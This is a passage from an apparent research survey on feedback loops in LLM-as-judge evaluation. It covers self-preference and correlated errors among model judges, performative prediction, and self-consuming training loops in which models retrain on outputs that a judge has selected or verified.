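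Outside that range, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to mixtures of models, with a stability result that holds however the data respond. In the example, choosing at random between predictions of 0.5 and 0.499 is almost stable, because the outcomes are evenly split and no single prediction does noticeably better.

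A stable model, one that retraining no longer changes, need not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a signal alone would make the chance of heads 70%, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to that chance. Retraining moves the forecast from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, which matches the actual chance of heads. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188. It overstates the chance of heads, which is then only 77%, but its error is lower because it makes the coin more predictable.

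*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning the pattern in the data from steering the data towards something more predictable. Either can reduce a predictor's error, and the 83% forecast does so by steering. The coin also shows that a self-fulfilling prediction need not be self-reinforcing in the sense used here. A higher forecast makes heads more likely, but the slope is only 0.2, so the effect dies out.

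*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to a stable model that has the highest loss of all. With one choice of constants, each round multiplies the model's parameter θ by 0.75, and the loss once the model is deployed is −θ²/4. Starting from θ = 1, the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 and then −0.08 as θ approaches 0, the worst point. Each round looks like an improvement to the developer because the new model beats the old one on data collected while the old model was deployed.

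Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability is also much easier than checking optimality. A developer can confirm that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

In the bank example, the borrower really does repay or default, so a stable model at least describes the world it has created. A stable LLM judge may not be accurate even in that sense, because a judge that learns from other judges' verdicts may have no such outcome to learn from. In the pull model with no anchor, the judges settle on the models' shared preference and agree completely. Retraining on their verdicts would reveal no error, however far they were from the human standard.

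### What one number leaves out

A judging loop is much more complicated than any of these maps, and the simplification can hide instability. Suppose the judge and the candidates can each deviate from what people want. In every generation, each side keeps half of its own deviation and picks up 0.8 of the other's. If both start at 0.1, both are at 0.13 after one generation and 0.37 after five. In an experiment that froze either side, the other would settle, but in the full loop both deviations keep growing. When the state has several numbers, a fixed point attracts only if deviations shrink in every direction, including combinations that no single measure tracks.

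An average can also hide a split. If half of the judges have a standard of 0 and half have a standard of 1, their average of 0.5 describes none of them. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites and measured properties such as toxicity and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one, and used it to estimate where the chain was heading and how strongly. Every fitted line implied an attractor. But for two Llama models, the texts' positivity gathered around two values, which the line could not show because a straight line with a slope below 1 has only one fixed point.

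Perdomo and colleagues show that when developers retrain on a large enough sample instead of on complete data, the model ends up within a small distance of the stable point, but noise keeps it moving. When there are two attractors, noise can also determine which one the system reaches. In the copying model, one or two builders' choices could tip a field of 20 systems, split evenly between the styles, toward either one, and a large enough shock could later push the field across the boundary.

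The proofs about contractions require limits on how strongly the update map responds to changes. Tacheny argues that nobody can verify such limits for language models that transform text, because the map has no formula and researchers can observe the text's meaning only through numerical approximations. The theorems therefore show which kinds of loop are possible, but researchers have to measure a particular judge's loop to find out which kind it is.

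The rule may also change from one generation to the next. Developers build new systems on top of ones they tuned for earlier judges, whereas the basic theory of performative prediction assumes, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, that the world reacts to each model as if it were the first. The anchor may weaken too. Dietz acknowledges that people find it increasingly hard to write test material that a language model cannot guess. The models' shared preference can also move as companies release new models. If it moves by 0.01 per generation in the pull model, with no anchor and k at 0.2, the judges' standard follows about 0.05 behind and never settles.

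## Whether model judges share a bias

In the pull model, all judges move towards a single preference p. Self-preference, the best-known bias of LLM judges, does not by itself create a shared preference. If a GPT judge favours GPT's answers and a Claude judge favours Claude's, the two push developers in different directions. Evaluation moves towards one biased standard only if judges share a bias or one judge does most of the grading.

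### Judges and their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 medical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. A judge that puts its own answer first may simply have written the best one, so Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

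$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}.$$

A judge's bias is the number of positions higher it ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If it ranks its answer third and the others place it fifth on average, the bias is +2. All eight judges had a positive bias, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an average of 1.22. The bias hardly changed when the judges received no grading criteria, and it fell by only 0.09 when they saw who had written each answer. In simulated consultations with patients, it averaged between 0.53 and 0.62. The study includes 13,760 judgments in total.

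Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, yet its bias was only 0.97 because the other judges also ranked those answers highly, at second on average. Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of competing answers, while the other judges placed them between fourth and fifth.

The comparison has two limits. The other judges are not the human standard, and the physicians' review is not finished, so Sol may sometimes be right about its own answers. Any preference that all eight judges share cancels out in the subtraction, so the measure shows only how the judges differ and cannot detect the shared bias that premise 1 depends on.

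When all eight models judge, self-preference mostly cancels out. Each judge has only one of the eight votes on its own model's answers, so even Sol's bias improves its average rank by only 0.37 positions. Excluding every model's vote on itself changes the final order only by moving Claude Sonnet 5 ahead of Sol. If Sol were the only judge, however, its average rank would be 1.7, compared with 4.7 from the other seven judges.

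### Opposite signs

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models favor their own answers and others disfavor them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 everyday requests. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted the rate at which the same judge chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

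Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had almost no preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although they intend it to. It counts each outside pair twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still seem to favour itself. Any bias that GPT-5 and Gemini share also affects the pairs, since those two models determined which answers counted as equally good.

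*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread among ten judges. On one set of prompts, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network to pull each judge's scores towards the panel's consensus. On 100 prompts with human labels, the average correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.81. This suggests that much of the original error was specific to individual judges, because moving towards a consensus cannot remove an error that all the judges share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a preference for wordy answers if most judges have it.

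### How much self-preference survives better controls

A judge may also choose its own bad answer because it fails to detect that the answer is bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They collected comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival, and asked the judge again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

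On a set of general requests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave 37.6% of its vote to its own losing answers and 32.7% to the substitutes, a self-preference of 4.9 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remaining tenth is an average over judges that differed widely. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while GPT-4 favoured other models' losing news summaries by a similar margin.

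The same objection applies only partly to the medical study. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers seventh, so a little randomness could explain why Qwen placed them slightly higher. But randomness can't explain Sol's bias, because Sol placed its own answers almost at the top, while the other judges placed them in the middle.

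Sol could be responding to its own way of writing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each pick 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten models then scored the selections. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. But once Chae and colleagues adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, the preference disappeared among the eight judges that used enough of the scale to be informative.

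Self-preference returned when the prompt labeled a selection as the judge's own. All ten judges scored a selection higher with that label than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had made it. The difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. In the medical study, real model names had slightly reduced self-preference, so the wording of the label may matter. Evaluators can avoid the effect by leaving labels out.

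*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared judges given different characters in training. The judges scored the same stories, so story quality cannot explain the differences in their scores. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own model family.

These experiments suggest that self-preference is real in some judges, smaller than early measurements implied, and largely a response to features of the text. This last point matters for premise 1, because a judge that responds to familiar features rather than authorship itself should also favour other models that share those features. The medical study offers weak evidence of this. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions better than judges from other families did. Half of those rankings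 concern the judge's own answer and half its sibling's. If both halves count equally, the preference for a sibling's answer is about 1.2 positions, almost as large as the preference for the judge's own. Ansari and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their analysis cannot separate the two preferences.

### A preference for similar models

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference across model families. They measured the similarity of two models by how often the models chose the same option in a multiple-choice test, corrected for chance with the same formula as Cohen's κ. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree on 52% by chance, with both right on 49% and both choosing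 the same wrong option on 3%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

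Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, self-preference could gradually become a shared bias, because similar judges that each favour answers like their own will favour many of the same answers, even if neither favours the other's developer.

### Nine judges and two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" neither implies nor contradicts "A man is playing for a large crowd". Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label.

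The errors of two judges had an average correlation r of 0.391. If n judges have equally variable errors and every pair has the same correlation, averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

independent judges would. With no correlation the panel would count as nine judges, and with perfect correlation as one. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

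All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%). If their errors were independent, there would be less than one such pair on average. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Judges' errors can be correlated without a shared bias, because some items are harder than others. Suppose half of the items are hard, and two judges err independently on each item, with a 10% chance of error on easy items and a 50% chance on hard ones. Each judge is wrong 30% of the time. If that rate applied to every item, both would be wrong on 9% of items, but they are both wrong on 13%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.19, and nine such judges would count as only 3.6 judges with uncorrelated errors.

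To allow for this, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. Shuffling preserves each group's average difficulty but breaks any other link between the judges' errors. It reduced the correlation from 0.391 to 0.060. Three groups measure difficulty only coarsely, and what is hard for people may not be what is hard for models. But if an item is easy for people and hard for every model, the judges depart from the human standard together, as premise 1 describes.

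Ambiguous labels could also be a cause, since the most common of 100 people's answers sometimes falls well short of a majority. But the panel still counted as only 2.67 judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Premise 1 also requires the errors to lean the same way, and some did. People labelled 16.5% of the sentence pairs as contradictions. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction". A developer who trained a model on these labels would teach it to label too many pairs as contradictions, and using all nine judges would not correct this.

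Choosing judges from different companies would not eliminate shared errors. Judges from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation.

The task is still quite different from grading essays or chatbots. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where a judge chooses the better of two answers to a request. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, which made the nine judges equivalent to two independent judges. Yet their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time.

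### The same wrong answers

Earlier work found the pattern in much larger groups of models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 exam questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong option out of nine.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen wrong options at random. That baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and may mislead people too. But more accurate pairs of models agreed on their errors more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models shared a developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*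 (2026) reported that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kim and colleagues also show how shared mistakes distort grading when a judge uses its own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, and a weaker model is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. On the 20% that the judge misses, the weaker model gives the same wrong answer as the judge 60% of the time. The judge marks those answers correct, which raises the weaker model's score from 60% to 72%. A model that is right on 90% of questions would score at most 86% if it matched the judge's wrong answers at the same rate when both were wrong, because the judge would reject its correct answers to questions the judge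 misses. Judges with the same misconceptions would all distort scores in the same direction, and a developer could raise a model's score by copying those misconceptions.

In a third test, which is closer to ordinary judging, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The gaps between each model's ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. Part of this correlation must come from errors in the human ratings, because if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model appears too generous on it.

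A rising correlation between errors can go together with a falling amount of shared error. If two judges are each wrong with probability e and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability

$$e^2 + r\,e(1-e).$$

If two judges are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 17% of items. If each is wrong 5% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong on 3%. Better judges may therefore make more similar mistakes and still mislead developers less often. This is most likely for questions with correct answers, where judges have improved most. Judges could still share preferences after most of their shared factual errors have gone.

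### Which biases the judges have in common

A preference for longer answers is the best candidate for a shared bias, though one of Soumik's judges preferred shorter ones. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions better on average, after they accounted for the question, judge, author and order. Some of that gain may reflect useful detail.

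A whole panel of judges can share a position bias without pulling evaluation toward any particular model. In Kohli's test on RewardBench, all nine judges leaned towards the answer labelled A, but the labels were random, so no particular model benefited and no developer could exploit the bias.

The evidence for a shared bias is weaker for style. Soumik found a large style bias, but judges may not share it, because each might prefer its own habits. Goel and colleagues measured similarity in multiple-choice answers, which shows shared knowledge and mistakes but not a shared preference for headings or lists.

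Judges that favour their own model or family favour different models, so this can create a shared bias only where one company's models do most of the judging. Medical benchmarking may be one such field. According to Ansari and colleagues, OpenAI's models are the most common judges there, and the two OpenAI models in their study had the largest self-preference of the eight models.

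## When the judge stays fixed and the systems adapt to it

If one judge does most of the grading in a field, developers who tune their systems to its verdicts all face the same bias. In the simplest feedback loop, the judge stays fixed while the systems adapt. Most of the theory concerns models that learn from a selection of their own outputs.

Research on models that train on their own outputs began with loops that had no judge. Over successive generations, such a model loses quality or variety, which is called model collapse. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) tested this on language models that generated logic expressions, which a program can check. The expressions stayed correct but became less varied, at a rate that depended on how much of the training data the models had generated. Fresh data slowed the decline but did not stop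 it. Adding a judge to such a loop favors some correct expressions over others, so the outputs narrow toward what the judge prefers.

### Retraining on a judge's picks

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, start from how people use image generators. Midjourney shows a user four pictures for each request, the user enlarges one, and the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that can train later models. In the mathematical version, a model produces K candidates, and each output x has a fixed reward r(x). The user, or an LLM judge in the user's place, picks candidate $x_k$ with probability

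$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)}}.$$

The next model trains only on the picks, and the theory assumes that it reproduces their distribution exactly.

Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model of generation t produces x. The share of x among the picks is $p_t(x)$ multiplied by

$$\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \text{the sum of } e^{r} \text{ over the } K-1 \text{ rivals}},$$

averaged over the rivals it might meet. With many candidates, the denominator is close to K times the average of $e^r$ over everything the model produces. The K then cancels:

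$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^r$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that people find lists and plain paragraphs equally good, but the judge's reward for lists is 0.2 higher. This bias is weak, since the judge picks a list over a plain paragraph only 55% of the time. The rescaling affects both styles equally, so each round multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. If half the answers are lists at the start, the share rises to 55% after one round, 88% after ten and 98% after twenty. If only 1% are lists at the start, the share reaches half after 23 rounds.

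Fewer candidates slow the process. With two per request, the share of lists reaches 73% after ten rounds and 88% after twenty. The earlier bullet-point loop is this two-candidate case with a reward gap of 0.41.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the starting model sometimes produces outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to those outputs alone, in the same relative proportions they had at the start. If two styles tie for the highest reward and begin at 30% and 10%, they end at 75% and 25%. The starting model therefore affects the result only when outputs tie for the highest reward, or when the model never produces the outputs that the judge would score highest.

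The loop is also related to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises a model's reward but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. With many candidates, t rounds of the loop give the same model as one such run with a penalty weight of 1/t. Ten rounds of mild selection are therefore equivalent to one run with a penalty weight of 1/10.

The theorem holds for any fixed reward, whether or not it matches what people want, despite the paper's title. If the reward is the value to people plus a bias, the loop maximises the sum. For example, suppose a model starts with 10% clear, 10% flashy and 80% poor answers. Clear answers are worth 1 to people and get a reward of 1, flashy answers are worth 0.5 but get 1.2, and poor answers are worth 0 and get 0.

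| Round | Average value to people | Average reward from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The early rounds mostly remove poor answers, which people and the judge both rate poorly. After that, the choice is between clear answers and flashy ones, and the judge's bias determines the result. The judge's scores keep rising throughout, so a developer who stopped after four rounds would have a much better model than at the start and would see no sign of a problem in the scores.

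Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images, and selection kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the generator was producing almost only planes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward didn't target any class, but the class shares kept diverging because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A judge told to reward accuracy could have a similar effect if it recognises accuracy more easily in one style of writing.

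### Adding real data

Real data added in every generation act as an anchor. In the example with lists, suppose half of the real texts are lists. If real texts make up 1% of each training set, the share of lists settles at 97%. With 10% real texts it settles at 79%, and with 50% at 55%. As in the pull model, the bias shrinks gradually as the anchor gets stronger but never disappears completely.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results for a loop that starts from the real data. The average of $e^r$ stays above its level in the real data, so selection still has an effect. The model also stays within a fixed distance of the real data if real data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the training data, which is 50% with two candidates and 75% with four. In their image experiment, real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, and the class shares remained roughly even while the reward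 rose and then levelled off.

Both the kind and the amount of real data the developer adds matter. Wei and colleagues, whose model lets users' taste change with the outputs, tried to keep each of four picture classes at 8% or more of a generator's output. When half of the training data were real pictures spread evenly over all ten classes, all four classes were below 8% after 20 rounds. When only a third were real but the mix favoured those four classes, all four stayed above 8%.

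### Raters who disagree

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the theory to people with different tastes. They add a random term ε(x) to each reward. With many candidates, the update keeps its form, but the average of the exponentials over people takes the place of $e^r$:

$$Q(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r(x)+\varepsilon(x)}\big].$$

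Without real data, the loop converges to the outputs with the highest Q. These may not have the highest average reward, because the exponential in Q gives extra weight to high rewards. Suppose that half of the raters give joking answers a reward of 2 and the other half give them −2, while everyone gives sober answers 1. Q is 3.8 for joking answers and 2.7 for sober ones, so the loop converges to joking answers, even though half of the raters strongly dislike them and their average reward is 0, compared with 1 for sober answers.

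This result depends on a questionable assumption. Zhao and colleagues draw the random term separately for every candidate, as if a different person rated each one. If one person rated all the candidates for each request, raters who hate jokes would nearly always pick a sober answer. With that change and the same rewards, a calculation gives a stable mixture with about 24% jokes. Disagreement between LLM judges with opposite tastes could likewise preserve variety if each judge handles whole comparisons. The loop therefore tends most strongly toward one style when a single judge, or several judges with the same bias, makes all the picks.

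Zhao and colleagues also prove that the process converges to a single end state when the share of real data exceeds (K − 1)/K, because the update is then a contraction. They leave open whether it does so for smaller shares and a limited number of candidates. The two-style example settles even with 1% real data, so exceeding the threshold is sufficient but not always necessary.

Without real data, a tiny change in the rewards can completely change the end state. Two styles with equal rewards keep their shares forever, but if the rewards differ by 0.001, the less rewarded style eventually disappears. That would take thousands of rounds, since the favoured style needs 2,000 to go from 50% to 88%.

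All of these results concern one model that learns from its own outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that also train on each other's outputs, such as one that captions images and one that draws them from text. With enough real data, the pair converges to a stable point, in the sense used for performative prediction. But increasing the share of human-selected data for one model can make that model satisfy people less in the long run, because the extra selection also changes the other model, whose outputs the first model trains on. A developer who tunes a model more heavily to a judge might likewise end up with a lower score from that judge.

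### Filtering with a yes-or-no verdict

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a judge that only accepts or rejects. They call it a verifier. Their theory uses linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from features x, such as a flat's price from its size and location. The true coefficients are θ*. The verifier has its own coefficients, $\theta_c$, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center, and its bias is the distance between the two. In each round, the current model generates examples, the verifier filters them, and the developer fits a new model to those that remain. The verifier accepts an example if

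$$|y - x^{\top}\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c,$$

which means that y is close enough to what the verifier's own coefficients predict. Here r is a tolerance for error in those coefficients, not a reward, and $\sigma_c$ allows for ordinary noise.

Let $\Delta_k$ be the expected squared distance between the estimate after k rounds and the verifier's coefficients. For a suitable choice of synthetic features, Yi and colleagues prove that there is a constant ρ below 1 such that

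$$\Delta_k \le \rho^{2k}\Delta_0 + d\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}}+\frac{\rho^{3}}{n_{k-2}}+\dots+\frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right).$$

The first term is what remains of the initial distance from the verifier's coefficients, and it shrinks in every round. The second term comes from random error. Here d is the number of coefficients, σ² is the noise in y, and $n_j$ measures how many accepted examples round j provides. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the second term also vanishes and the estimate converges to $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster but doesn't change its limit.

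To see why, suppose that a model is estimating one unknown number, whose true value is 0. The model generates values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on its current estimate. The verifier keeps only values between −0.5 and 1.5, a range centred on 0.5, and their average becomes the next estimate. If the first estimate is 0, the verifier removes more low values than high ones, so the next three estimates are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.49.

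The slope of this update equals the fraction of the bell curve's variance that remains after filtering. Cutting off both ends always reduces the variance, so the slope is below 1 and the update is a contraction. If the verifier accepted everything, the slope would be 1 and random errors would accumulate, as they did for the wandering standard.

The same update can help at first and then do harm. If the estimate starts at −1 because the original data were few and misleading, it moves to 0.11, 0.39 and 0.47 over the next three rounds. Its error falls from 1 to 0.11 and then rises towards 0.5, because the estimate passes the true value on its way to the verifier's. Filtering reduces the random error that comes from a small sample but replaces it with the verifier's systematic error. This helps as long as the random error is larger, and it never does harm if the verifier is unbiased.

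Yi and colleagues also prove that a filter with a limit on only one side has no such resting point. If a verifier rejects short answers but never long ones, the accepted answers are always longer on average than the full set of answers. In the one-number model, length would keep increasing, but more slowly as fewer answers fall below the limit.

These conclusions depend on how the model learns. In the regression, each new model spreads its outputs around the new estimate with the same noise as before, so it keeps producing some that the verifier rejects. The models in Ferbach and colleagues' theory can learn any distribution. After one round, such a model would produce only outputs that a yes-or-no judge accepts, so the loop would stop. Real language models are somewhere between these two cases, so neither theorem determines how fast a particular one would adapt.

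### Tests of the filtering theory

Yi and colleagues tested the theory in three settings. In one, a simulated regression with a biased verifier, the sample grew from 100 to 5,500 examples over 60 rounds, and the estimate converged to the verifier's coefficients instead of the true ones. It converged faster with stricter verifiers. This confirms the theorem in a setting where its assumptions hold.

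For images, the developers trained a small generator on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered outputs. A separate network, the verifier, estimated how likely each picture was to be real, and they kept the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The best retrained generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without a filter made the pictures much worse.

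The generator got this close because the strongest verifier had been trained on 60,000 real images, so its verdicts carried information missing from the generator's training data. With verifiers trained on less real data, the pictures stopped improving early or even got worse. Yi and colleagues also kept an equal share of each digit, because otherwise the digits easiest to draw would have dominated the training data.

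In the third test, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, summarised news articles over 15 rounds. After each round, the developers retrained it on the 12.5% of its summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 score, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. Scores on new articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while retraining without a filter brought no clear gain. Because the filter was ROUGE-1, the test did not involve a biased LLM judge. The final scores also used ROUGE-1, so they don't measure whether the summaries became better for readers or whether favouring shared words did any harm.

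### A loop in which users leave

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that train on their own answers while the mix of users changes. If a model serves one group badly, members of that group may stop using it, so the next round of training includes fewer of their requests. In the main experiment, the models continued news articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. A classifier then labelled the political leaning of their continuations of 1,000 test articles, half from each side.

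Llama 3.1 8B, first trained on real articles, wrote right-leaning continuations 55.9% of the time. After three more generations of training on its own text, that share rose to 71.4%. With real articles in every generation, it rose only to 59.8%, so the self-generated text caused most of the increase.

The changing mix of users is a less convincing cause. Wang and colleagues reduced the left-leaning share of requests from 40% to 22% on a fixed schedule, so the model's behaviour did not affect who left. For Llama 2 7B, the final figure was 74.0% with this schedule and 74.6% when the shares stayed constant, so the bias grew even when no users left.

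By contrast, another measure of bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems, shrank over the generations. Overall accuracy also fell, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

None of these runs had a judge that picked the better answers, though a preliminary run came closer. An automatic detector scored the news texts for coherence, and the model learned to favour the higher-scoring text in each pair. The right-leaning share of its texts fell from 63.1% to 61.3% over three generations, while coherence improved. Ferbach and colleagues' confidence experiment had the opposite result because its reward was connected with the class of the picture. Whether a judge's picks amplify a bias therefore depends on whether that bias is correlated with what the judge rewards.

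### Why converging outputs do not reveal a moving standard

The theorems of Ferbach and colleagues and of Yi and colleagues hold the standard constant, as with the bullet-point judge. They support premise 3 for outputs, because a fixed bias can affect outputs more with each generation, but they cannot support it for the standard itself.

Converging outputs are not evidence of bias either, because an accurate judge also eliminates low-scoring answers, and an unbiased verifier also draws different starting estimates together. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to compare the outputs with what people want. The judge's own scores become less useful as the loop converges, because the differences between the outputs' rewards disappear.

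Adding real data to these loops also corrects only the candidates. If human texts make up half of every training set, the share of lists stays near 55%, but the judge still prefers lists as much as before. If the developer stops adding human texts, the share starts rising again.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the standard was the taste of simulated users, which moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's average output in each round. Changing that rate mainly affected how fast the taste drifted. With no real data, a generator whose users initially preferred planes produced over 95% planes after 20 rounds, and one whose users initially preferred cats shifted towards cats. A fixed taste for planes had produced the same collapse in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, so this result does not show that the collapse required a moving taste. An experiment on a moving standard would have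 to retrain the judge and then test it on answers that had not changed.

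## When the judge learns from model verdicts

A judge's standard can shift if developers train each new judge on the verdicts of an earlier one. Researchers who study how languages evolve call this kind of process iterated learning. Each learner sees examples the previous learner produced, infers a rule that could have produced them, and produces examples for the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves where such a chain ends if the learners reason by the laws of probability.

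Their learners start with a prior, the probability that they give each hypothesis before they see any examples. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the examples d to give the posterior, the learner's belief in hypothesis h after seeing them:

$$P(h\mid d) = \frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

### A chain with two standards

Suppose a judge has one of two standards. Under standard A it prefers the longer of two equally good answers, and under standard B the shorter. A judge follows its standard in 80% of its verdicts. Each new judge starts with a prior of 0.7 for A and receives one verdict from its predecessor.

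If the verdict favours the longer answer, the new judge's belief in A rises to

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.8}{0.7\times 0.8 + 0.3\times 0.2} = 0.903.$$

If the verdict favours the shorter answer, the belief falls to 0.368. In the simplest version of the theory, learners sample from their beliefs, so a judge whose belief in A is 0.903 adopts A 90.3% of the time. The probability that the next judge adopts A is therefore

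$$0.8\times 0.903 + 0.2\times 0.368 = 0.796$$

after a judge with standard A, and

$$0.2\times 0.903 + 0.8\times 0.368 = 0.475$$

after a judge with standard B. If x is the probability that the current judge has standard A, the probability for the next judge is

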